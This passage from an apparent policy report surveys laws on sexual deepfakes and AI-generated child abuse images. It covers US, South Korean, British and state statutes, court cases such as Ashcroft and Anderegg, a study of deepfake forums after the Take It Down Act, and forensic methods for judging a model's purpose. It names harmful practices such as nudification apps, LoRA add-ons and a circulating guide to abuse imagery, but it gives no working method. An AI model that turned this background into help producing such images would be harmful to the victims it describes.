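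Supporters of removal rules answer that victims most need speed. In January 2024, people viewed one deepfake of the singer Taylor Swift 47 million times before X suspended the account that posted it. Amanda Manyame of Equality Now, an international women's rights organisation, told The Markup that many survivors do not want a legal process and "just want that content gone". She added that companies already remove pictures of children quickly and could do the same for adults. The Act also offers some protection against abuse by requiring the person making a request to sign it and state a good-faith belief that the picture appeared without consent.

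These replies justify a short deadline, but not the lack of safeguards. Congress could punish people who knowingly file false requests, as copyright law does, without extending the deadline.

Some digital-rights campaigners prefer lawsuits to removal orders. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* backs a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, arguing that its specific wording protects online speech. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), victims would have ten years to sue and could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could sue people who made or shared a deepfake, or who requested and received one. Labelling the picture as fake would not be a defence.

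The bill would therefore cover private creation, which the federal crime omits. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it. The celebrity Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026)). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

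### South Korea's repeated amendments

South Korea had a deepfake offence five years before the United States had a federal one. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang et al., 2026) traces how South Korea's legislature came to create that offence, using legal records, press reports and earlier research. The original act on sexual crimes, passed in 1994, already punished people who used communications media to harass others sexually. Legislators then kept adding to that act, its successors and a few related laws.

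| Year | What had come to public attention | What legislators added |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A videotape of boys assaulting a schoolgirl, which people copied and sold | Filming someone sexually without consent |
| 2006 | The trade in such recordings, increasingly online | Selling, screening or distributing them |
| 2018 | File-hosting companies that profited from secret films | A duty on online services to keep secretly filmed material off their sites |
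| 2020 | The "Nth Room" chat groups, whose operators blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos | Sexual fakes; possessing, buying or viewing secret films; sharing a picture that the person had agreed to have taken |
| 2024 | Groups on the messaging app Telegram that made deepfakes of people they knew | Possessing, buying or viewing sexual fakes |

Before 1998, prosecutors had to rely on an older crime, and they charged the schoolgirl in the videotape with helping to create obscene material. A court put her on probation. The law treated the tape as an offence against public morals, and so treated her as a participant in that offence.

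The later amendments extended the law from the person filming to the seller, the hosting company and finally the viewer. Each change followed how people were committing the abuse at the time. The 2018 duty, for example, came as investigators were uncovering a "cartel" of file-hosting site owners. These owners also secretly owned the companies that victims paid to remove videos, so they profited from both hosting and removal. Prosecutors linked about 3.88 million illegal videos to one central figure.

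South Korea's most avoidable omission dates from 2020, when legislators passed a package of reforms that criminalized possessing or watching secretly filmed material and producing sexual fakes, but not possessing or watching the fakes. A 2024 amendment, passed after another scandal, added that offence. It also made clear that prosecutors do not have to prove that someone meant to distribute the material. The need to prove this had given suspects an easy defence.

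South Korea's deepfake offence had been in force for four years by 2024, so the lack of a law cannot explain the scale of the abuse that journalists and police found that year. One Telegram group had more than 220,000 participants and a bot that produced a sexual image within five to seven seconds of receiving a woman's photograph. Victims came from more than 500 schools. Users paid in cryptocurrency, and Telegram did not cooperate with investigators. In September, about 6,000 women protested in Seoul against legislators, lenient courts and unwilling police.

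### Why police figures cannot settle the matter

A Korean police analysis cited by Cha and colleagues found that camera crimes rose from 3.6% of sexual crimes in 2006, the year of the amendment on distribution, to 24.9% in 2015. On its face, this increase suggests that the amendment failed.

But several other things could have produced the same rise. Smartphones gave almost everyone a good camera during those nine years. The figure is also a share, so it would have grown if other recorded sexual crimes had fallen. And publicity about a new offence encourages victims to report it, so a rising count can be a sign that the law has begun to work. Korean victims previously had good reason not to report, since police often told them that online offenders were too hard to trace.

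Arrest figures have a further problem, because an amendment changes whom the police can arrest. The 2024 amendment made it an offence under this law just to watch deepfakes in a Telegram group. Each group has many more viewers than makers, so arrests could multiply even if no more deepfakes were made. Arrests could also fall, either because offenders had stopped or because they had moved to an app the police could not monitor.

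All such comparisons lack an estimate of what would have happened without the amendment. Two researchers at Princeton University tried to produce one for the Take It Down Act.

### Three forums after the Take It Down Act

On 28 April 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Act, which made the President's signature all but certain. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Reporters suspected a connection between the two events, but nobody has confirmed one. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats them as a single shock and examines whether people then posted fewer sexual fakes elsewhere.

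The researchers collected weekly counts from three sites between November 2024 and September 2025, withholding the names of two to avoid advertising them. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes, and Website B is an image board where users label their posts with tags such as "AI-generated". The third is the adult requests board of 4chan, an anonymous and barely moderated forum. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts there and found that 86.1% asked someone to make a sexual fake. The targets were often girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates, and most seemed to be private individuals.

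They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the shock. For each category that contained fakes, a program found a weighted mix of other pornographic categories on the same site whose combined activity had closely matched its own before 28 April. Without the shock, the two should have continued to match, so any gap after that date is the estimated effect.

A gap can also open by chance, so the researchers ran the same calculation on each of the other categories as if the Act had targeted it. For each category, they divided the average squared gap after the shock by the average squared gap before it, then ranked the categories by this ratio. If the category the Act actually targeted ranks first among 27, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

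| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
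| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven measures rose by more than expected from the comparison categories, and none fell significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved the activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. They compare the shock with two 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking. Two large advertising sites closed after Congress passed those laws, but within months advertisements increased again on sites abroad.

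People who had left MrDeepfakes probably account for only part of the increase. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts there, or about 134 a week over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times that many weekly posts. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier than its average by the end, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

Better software may have caused the increase, which is the main reason to doubt that the Act did. The comparison categories contained ordinary pornography, so they would not have grown when AI tools became cheaper and more convincing, and the method would have counted the whole difference as an effect of the Act. Posts on Website A also began to pull ahead in mid-March, six weeks before the House voted. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act, or reacted to a British online safety deadline on 16 March.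 When they moved the starting date back to that deadline, the gap was about the same size, at 762.7 posts a week, which confirms that activity rose but does not help to identify the cause.

The 4chan result is the least reliable. With only ten boards to rank, the lowest p-value the test could produce was 0.100, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its users were still coming back when the House voted. On Website B, users who wanted to avoid attention could have replaced the "Celebrities" tag with "AI-generated", which would lower the first count and raise the second even if they posted the same pictures. Also, not every picture with the AI tag shows a real person.

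The study is much better evidence that the Act did not quickly reduce the posting of fakes on these sites. A strong deterrent should have produced a visible drop somewhere, even if better software was increasing the number of fakes posted. But the study measured how people responded to the new crime only through September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything and a year before anyone was sentenced.

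The removal rule will also work differently on each of the three sites. Website B appears to honour removal requests and keeps a list of more than 700 people and companies whose material it will not host. Posts on 4chan vanish within days, often before anyone could process a request. Website A, which had the clearest increase in fakes, offers no way to request removal, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize.

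## Computer-generated child abuse images: a ban written before the technology

Most of the laws described so far came after somebody had misused a tool. The main exception is the laws against computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. The UK Parliament banned these images in 1994 and the US Congress in 1996, more than 25 years before anyone with a laptop could produce one by typing a description. The British wording still covers AI images. The US Supreme Court struck down the central provision of the American law in 2002, and that ruling still limits what prosecutors can charge.

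### What Congress banned in 1996

American governments can generally ban pornography only if it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children without proving obscenity, because making such images involves abusing a child and circulating them harms the child again. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states also ban possessing the images at home.

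Until 1996, federal law defined "child pornography" as images made using actual minors. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of that year added three categories. The first was any picture, including a computer-generated one, of sexual conduct by someone who is, or "appears to be", a minor. The second was the "morphed" image, an innocent picture of a real child altered to look sexual. The third was any sexually explicit picture advertised or described in a way that "conveys the impression" that it showed a minor. Possession carried up to five years in prison for a first offence, and distribution up to fifteen.

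Morphing was already common, so that part of the Act addressed an existing problem. Congress looked further ahead with the "appears to be" clause. It found that abusers might use artificial images to persuade children to take part in sexual acts, or to feed their own sexual appetites. It also predicted that as software improved, prosecutors would find it harder to prove that a picture showed a real child. The clause applied no matter how a picture was made, so it would have covered the output of today's image generators without amendment.

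### *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*

A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, a publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer challenged the first and last categories. Four federal appeals courts had upheld the Act in other cases, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for the challengers. The Supreme Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit on 16 April 2002, in opinions available on FindLaw.

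Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. First, *Ferber* had allowed a ban because making the pictures harms children, and this reasoning did not apply to a wholly artificial image, which "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Second, *Ferber* had suggested that artists who needed such a scene could use a young-looking adult or a simulation, and the Act now made that alternative a crime.

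The clause was also too broad. It covered anyone who appeared to be under 18, and it made no exception for works of value. Kennedy thought it could apply to a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology, or to a graphic film version of *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is 13. He also mentioned *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, which had recently won Academy Awards. A single explicit scene could make the owner of such a film a criminal, whatever the merit of the rest.

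The government argued that the ban was needed to prevent other harms, and Kennedy rejected each argument. Abusers might use the images to win a child's trust, but they can misuse cartoons and sweets in the same way, and the state does not ban those. He held that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify suppressing speech. He found it implausible that artificial images would sustain the market for real ones, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer picture would do. The difficulty of telling artificial images from real ones did not justify the ban either, because the state may not ban lawful speech for resembling unlawful speech.

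The Act offered a defence to people who could show that they had used only adults, but not to those who merely possessed the material or had made it on a computer. Someone could still go to prison after proving that software had drawn the whole picture and no child was involved.

Chief Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that film-makers had made *Traffic* and *American Beauty* while the Act was in force, so it had apparently not deterred them. He would have read the clause narrowly, to cover little more than computer images that a viewer could not distinguish from photographs of real children. Justice O'Connor agreed with the majority about young-looking adults but would have kept the ban on wholly computer-made images. Only two other justices agreed with her on that point.

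Justice Thomas voted with the majority on the result. He thought the government's best argument was the difficulty of proving that images showed real children, but the government could not name one defendant acquitted because the pictures might be computer-generated. He wrote that if technology later made the laws against real abuse images unenforceable, the government should be free to try a narrower ban. Congress had acted before it had evidence of the harm, and it needed that evidence to defend the law under the First Amendment.

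### The 2003 replacement

Congress passed the PROTECT Act the next year. In one part of the definition of child pornography, it replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", which removed paintings and drawings from that part. It also created a separate offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, for a visual depiction "of any kind" that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. The section explicitly covers computer-generated images and applies even if the minor does not exist.

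The new offence avoids much of the constitutional problem in *Ashcroft* because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. It does not cover *Romeo and Juliet*, since a work with serious artistic value cannot be obscene. But prosecutors have to persuade a jury that the images meet the *Miller* test, which they need not do when the child is real.

The offence also covers pictures that aren't realistic. A jury convicted Eddie Seaton of receiving obscene anime images, and he argued on appeal that they showed no real children. The Eighth Circuit answered that obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional, according to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*.

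Nobody challenged the ban on morphed images in *Ashcroft*, and Kennedy noted that such pictures affect real children and so are closer to those in *Ferber*. The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026) notes that federal courts have since consistently read the law to cover altered pictures of an identifiable child, citing appeals rulings from 2005, 2011 and 2012. The wording Congress wrote in 1996 therefore covers a deepfake of a real pupil.

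### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023, Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. According to the government's allegations, set out in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), the police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government alleges that he had installed Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures, on his own laptop, used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children, and explained his method to the minor.

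The government charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and conceded that no actual child appeared in them. It also charged him with sending such material to a minor. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, the deputy attorney general said that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "generated by AI is still CSAM", which is only partly true in constitutional law.

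Anderegg challenged the possession charge under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), where the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene films at home. *Osborne* had made an exception for abuse images of real children, and the government wanted the same exception for artificial ones. The district court refused and dismissed the charge in 2025. It kept the other charges, so Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* argued that prosecutors still had sufficient means to deal with such cases.

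The Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026. Law.co's text of *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) shows that the government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by pointing out that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet. Judge Lee replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned only pornography showing adults, but Lee found that the ruling had depended on the privacy of the home, whatever the films showed.

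The remaining question was whether protecting real children justified an exception. The government argued that abusers use artificial images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal and sustain the market for real ones, and that investigators can no longer tell the two apart. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in *Ashcroft*. It had left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between artificial images and abuse, but Lee found that the government had merely repeated its old case. The judges also looked at the research themselves, without reaching a conclusion. They admitted misgivings about applying *Ashcroft* to modern software, but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

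In a separate opinion joined by one colleague, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance. He recalled Thomas's warning and wrote that, according to some experts, the day Thomas described may have arrived. He also made an argument the government had not. Researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers want real images to train on, artificial images may increase the demand for real ones, which is the kind of harm that *Osborne* allowed states to fight. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also thinks the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

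After *Anderegg*, federal law treats the main kinds of image as follows, at least in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, where Seventh Circuit rulings bind the federal trial courts.

| Image | Distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a real child | Crime | Crime |
| Real, identifiable child in an altered picture | Crime | Crime |
| Child who does not exist, obscene | Crime | Protected |
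| Child who does not exist, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The protection in the third row is narrower than it looks. A person who possesses an artificial image has usually made it or received it from someone. Seaton was convicted of receiving, and Anderegg still faces the charge of producing, although the appeals court has not ruled on whether a person may produce such images at home for himself. The protection also applies only inside the home. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* describes *United States v. Yener*, in which a federal trial court in January 2026 followed the first *Anderegg* ruling but refused to dismiss a possession charge because the defendant's phones were on him at a diner and in a storage unit.

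Losing the possession charge hurts prosecutors because possession is the easiest of these crimes to prove. They need only find the file, whereas to prove production or receipt, they also need evidence of how it got there. The worst harm would be to cases involving real children, if a defendant could raise a reasonable doubt by claiming that his pictures were computer-generated. Kennedy dismissed that danger when it was speculative, and his answer still binds lower courts now that it is much less speculative. If Congress had waited until image generators existed, it could have defended its ban with better evidence and without an adverse precedent.

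### Two models in the states

Since 2023 many states have amended their laws on child abuse images to deal with AI or computer-generated pictures. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* divides these laws into two groups. Some, such as Arizona's HB 2678, cover an AI image only if it depicts an actual minor. Others, such as Texas's SB 20, cover images that appear to show a child, whether or not the child exists.

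Arizona's model is the safer one in court because a real child is harmed. It also fills a gap that the federal morphing clause had closed long before. In October 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court held, in the case of a young teenager accused of using AI to make three classmates appear nude, that the state's law had not covered such pictures until recent amendments, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025). Under the legality principle, the amendments could not apply to what the teenager had already done. But Arizona's wording does not cover Anderegg's pictures, and it requires prosecutors to show that the child is real, which good software makes difficult.

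The Texas model avoids that problem but raises the constitutional one. Legislatures can reduce the constitutional risk by requiring obscenity, as section 1466A does. California's AB 1831, a January 2024 bill, covered "real or fictitious persons" whom a reasonable person would take for real children, but only in obscene material. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* objected that even this would punish private possession, the point on which the government later lost in *Anderegg*. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes that ruling as a potential test for Texas's law, though Seventh Circuit decisions do not bind courts in Texas.

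North Dakota took a bigger risk with HB 1386 of 2025, which expanded the definition of a minor to include a computer-generated representation of one. The possession offence, as the North Dakota Legislature describes it, covers any visual representation of sexual conduct by a minor and does not require obscenity. When applied to a child who does not exist, the offence is very close to the clause the Supreme Court struck down in 2002.

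### Britain's pseudo-photographs

The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally covered indecent photographs of children. In 1994 Parliament extended it to the "pseudo-photograph", defined as an image, made by computer graphics or any other means, that "appears to be a photograph". The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that this definition includes AI-generated images, so making, possessing or distributing them was already illegal when image generators arrived.

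The definition has lasted because it describes the result and leaves the method open. A drafter in 1994 could not have described a program like Stable Diffusion but could describe a picture that passes for a photograph, and AI developers later spent years trying to generate photorealistic images. If the new tools had produced something else, the definition might not have covered it. It does not cover drawings and cartoons, for example, so Parliament created a separate offence of possessing "prohibited images" in 2009.

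The British definition is also narrower than the American one in one respect, since it excludes Renaissance paintings, which don't look like photographs. That difference alone would probably not have saved it in the US Supreme Court. It resembles the narrow reading that Rehnquist proposed in his dissent, and Kennedy's first objection, that nobody harms a child in making the picture, applies to a convincing fake as much as to a painting. The British law survived mainly because no court had the power to strike it down. Congress and Parliament made nearly the same prediction about the technology, and both were right.

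The ban on the images did not cover the software or written instructions for making them. Possessing software that offenders had adapted to generate abuse images remained legal until Parliament made this an offence in the 2026 Act. The omission of written instructions was more avoidable. In 2015 Parliament made it a crime to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. It defined such abuse partly by reference to the 1978 Act but expressly excluded pseudo-photographs. That same year, it left altered pictures out of the offence of sharing private sexual images. In March 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered that users of dark-web forums were widely sharing a guide to making them with a mainstream AI model. Such images had been illegal since 1994, but the manual offence did not cover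 the guide, and Parliament did not pass an amendment to include such guides until April 2026.

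## Bans on the software that makes fake nude images

Most of the offences described so far punish the person who takes, makes or shares a picture. A Minnesota bill was aimed instead at the companies that provide nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. In February 2026 three women who supported the bill told a state House committee that a man they had known and trusted had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them into pornography. One of them said he had done the same to more than 80 others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes their testimony.

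Legislators who ban the software itself have to define it without also covering ordinary photo editors. Parliament had the same difficulty separating a car thief's device from a locksmith's, and the problem is worse with software that can do almost anything to a picture.

### Eleven kinds of technology and five laws

A website that makes fake nudes depends on many other businesses. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, used more than a hundred documents from researchers, journalists, campaigners and companies to sort the technologies involved into 11 categories with five roles.

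| Role | Technologies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; apps and websites for using the models | An early undressing app could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on women |
| Distribution | Websites and platforms where people post the images | MrDeepfakes, until it closed |
| Discovery | Deepfake forums; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Researchers found 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's |
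| Infrastructure | Sites for sharing models and code; hosting and sign-in services | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudification websites |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors | 47 state attorneys general asked them to turn such sellers away |

The title refers to what happens when someone acts against a single product. After Civitai, a website for sharing AI models, banned models of real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of those models to another site, Hugging Face. When X limited its Grok chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers during the January 2026 scandal, non-subscribers could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and app. Ding and her colleagues argue that laws that punish only individuals cannot prevent abuse on this scale.

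A review of 63 state laws from 44 states found that only five, or 7.9%, expressly target technology actors. Two of the five, from California and New York, concern websites that host the images, and the other three concern the technology for making them.

The true share is probably somewhat higher. The researchers took their 63 laws from one campaign group's list, and their five do not include the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025. According to Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, that act bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material, and also covers intimate images of adults. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* reports that California has also legislated against operators of nudification services. Even so, most states had not legislated against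 the makers of these tools. The Texas ban may not stop many makers either, because a developer could add a second, innocent feature and deny that abuse was the sole intent.

### Purpose, use and function

Tennessee's H0769, a 2025 law, makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or digital tools "designed for the purpose of creating" child sexual abuse material. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. As Ding and colleagues point out, a tool designed for abuse but never used could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. The reverse would be true of a general image generator with no safeguards, once someone had used it to make a deepfake.

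Minnesota's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user "nudify" a picture with it, or from doing so for the user. The ban applies regardless of the tool's purpose or the developer's precautions. To nudify is to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to an identifiable individual.

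The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added two offences for England and Wales to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66I covers tools that generate fake intimate images, and section 46A covers tools that generate child abuse images, including non-photographic ones such as cartoons.

| | Minnesota, HF 1606 | Section 66I | Section 46A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Letting a user nudify a picture, or doing it for them; advertising such a service | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator | The same acts, and possessing a generator |
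| Fault element | None stated | A reasonable person would consider that the thing was for this use | None stated, but see the defence |
| Main exemption or defence | The tool requires the user's own technical skill | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | The accused possessed or supplied it without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, besides damages | Three years in prison | Five years in prison |
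| Status | In force 1 August 2026; on hold since 2 October | In force since 29 June 2026 | No start date as of late August 2026 |

Section 66I applies if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would think the accused had made or supplied the thing for generating fake intimate images, so Mai and colleagues' description of the British offences as depending on intent is not quite right for this one. A developer who sincerely believes that his undressing app is for fashion shops could still be guilty. Prosecutors don't have to prove what he was thinking, which was a common difficulty with the older image-sharing offences. In return, Parliament gave developers a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps.

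Section 66I does not punish possession, so someone who downloads an undressing app commits no offence under it. If the victim is an adult, the law applies to him only when he creates a picture or asks someone else to. The section also protects internet companies that store a generator for a user, provided they did not know what it was and remove it promptly once they do. Minnesota's ban has no such exception for ignorance, although it preserves websites' federal immunity from lawsuits over what their users post.

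The government proposed section 66I on 23 February 2026 (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2026), and the offence took effect just over four months later. Section 46A carries a longer sentence, but the government's legislation website still marked it as "prospective" in late August. Unless ministers have since brought it into force, possessing software adapted for making child abuse images is still not an offence under that section.

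### *X.AI v. Ellison*

HF 1606 passed with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. It is a civil law, so nobody can go to prison for breaking it, but a company could be fined up to $500,000 for each unlawful picture, or $50 million for a hundred. An earlier draft made $500,000 the minimum for each violation, according to the Minnesota House Research Department.

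xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law was due to take effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the steps that followed. On 29 July the company asked for a temporary order to stop enforcement, and Judge Donovan Frank refused it on 31 July. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the length of the case. He reasoned that a company in real fear of irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not consider whether the law was likely to be constitutional.

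xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit overrode him and put the law on hold, after it had been in force for about nine weeks. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

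It is therefore hard to tell what the appeals judges think of the law. Courts normally suspend a statute only if the challenger seems likely to win, so the order suggests some doubt about HF 1606. But the judges may have disagreed with Frank only about xAI's delay, which was less than three months. In February the same court refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because the challenger, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

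### Is an image generator speech?

xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. It argues that HF 1606 also punishes companies for helping users make lawful pictures, and its complaint included satirical images of President Trump and of Musk himself in scant clothing (MPR News (2026)). The law has no exception for pictures of political, artistic, educational or medical value.

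Ellison's lawyers answered that Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, is a product and not speech. They argued that only its users express anything, and that xAI cannot defend those users' rights because it says it bans them from making fake nude images. They relied on a 2024 ruling in which an appeals court compared selling software that breaks copyright locks to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops.

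The comparison with lock picks is imperfect because a lock pick works the same way whatever the shop sells, while whether HF 1606 applies depends on what the picture shows. A company may let users edit a picture of a fully dressed politician to put him in a raincoat, but perhaps not in swimming trunks. Minnesota argued that putting a fully clothed person in a tight swimsuit would count as nudification because the person had not chosen to appear that way. Judges who follow Keller in treating the making of a picture as protected expression would probably see this as a limit on content. Willett's more lenient treatment of the Texas drone law would help Minnesota, but he was considering a limit on where people put a camera, not on what they photographed.

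The state argued that a satirist skilled in a program such as Photoshop could still make the same picture. It also argued that the law exempts parody, because a reasonable viewer would not take it for real. These arguments are hard to reconcile, since a satirist whose work was exempt would not need Photoshop. The second also depends on viewers recognizing the parody, and Grok's pictures can look like photographs.

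Minnesota's lawyers were more persuasive about why laws against sharing are not enough. A removal rule helps only after someone has found the picture, and a criminal charge requires an offender the police can identify and bring to court. More than half of victims do not know who did it, according to testimony the state cited. The lawyers compared relying on such laws to putting out buckets instead of fixing a leak. They also cited xAI's own figures for 2026, including about 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and 244 arrests. These figures show that other laws had not stopped the abuse, but also that the company was acting against it.

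Under HF 1606, a company breaks the law if even one user gets round its filter, however good the filter is. The state replied that xAI knew how to identify illegal uses and had still failed to prevent them. The law also bans nudifying a picture of a consenting adult, and the state replied that the adult could take a nude photograph instead. Neither rule seems necessary to protect victims. Section 66I has neither, and a company can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. If Minnesota loses, it could add a similar defence to its law, although it would then have to argue in court about which steps are reasonable.

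In the meantime, the ban affected more than undressing apps. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines (MPR News). The state treated this as evidence that the company could comply easily, since it could switch the features off in one place. The suspension could equally be evidence that the law discouraged lawful image-making, because a cautious company will block more than the law requires.

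### Why "made or adapted" is hard to prove

The British offences avoid much of Minnesota's overbreadth by covering only things made, adapted or supplied for a forbidden use. Their scope therefore depends heavily on a few words that do not correspond to any property engineers know how to measure. Mai and colleagues, of the British government's AI Security Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe the difficulties. They had no prosecutions under offences of this kind in England and Wales or the United States to draw on.

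An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust by training the model on examples. The file contains no statement of the model's purpose. A model may also be able to produce nudes even though nobody intended it to. Inpainting, for example, replaces a selected part of a picture with something that fits the rest. People use it to remove scratches from old photographs, but it can remove clothes in the same way. Earlier research suggests that inpainting can even restore a model's ability to depict nudity after developers thought they had trained it out.

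Offenders can also specialise a general model by training it further on selected pictures, which is called fine-tuning. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), produces a small add-on file that someone can make at home from a few pictures and share separately from the model. One study identified about 35,000 model variants, publicly available online, that could generate intimate images of particular people without their consent.

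Suppose the police seize a computer with an image model on it but no prompts, pictures or messages to show what the owner wanted. They could test the model by prompting it for a nude image. Researchers who tried this with 155 face-swapping services found that 70% produced one. But a positive result would prove only that the model can make such images, and the test itself may create an illegal one. The 2026 Act lets the government authorise approved organisations to carry out these tests, but the scheme was not yet operating when the paper appeared. The United States has no equivalent scheme.

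Investigators could instead try to find out what the model was trained on. A membership inference attack estimates whether a particular picture was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model performs better on it than on pictures outside that data. The method works best on small add-ons trained on few examples, and many abusive add-ons fit that description. But evidence for a court would need a very low rate of false matches, which current methods do not consistently achieve. Investigators also need to know which picture to test.

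A third method, Gaussian probing, examines the model without producing any picture. Researchers feed random noise through a model and its add-on, record the internal activity and train a classifier to recognise the patterns typical of add-ons for child abuse images. This could let a website screen files before publishing them. The method detects a category of image, but nobody has shown that it can detect a model specialised in one particular woman, which a case about an adult victim may require. Offenders might also learn to disguise their files.

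Mai and colleagues suggest also measuring propensity and uplift. Propensity is how readily a model produces abusive pictures compared with other kinds. Uplift is how much a tool adds to what people could do without it. Both are closer to the legal question than capability is, but researchers have mostly measured propensity in language models, and uplift is difficult to test experimentally because of the crimes involved. Nobody has yet decided how strong a propensity would prove that a person "adapted" a model for abuse, and a court would have to decide that however good the measurement was.

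### Three tools

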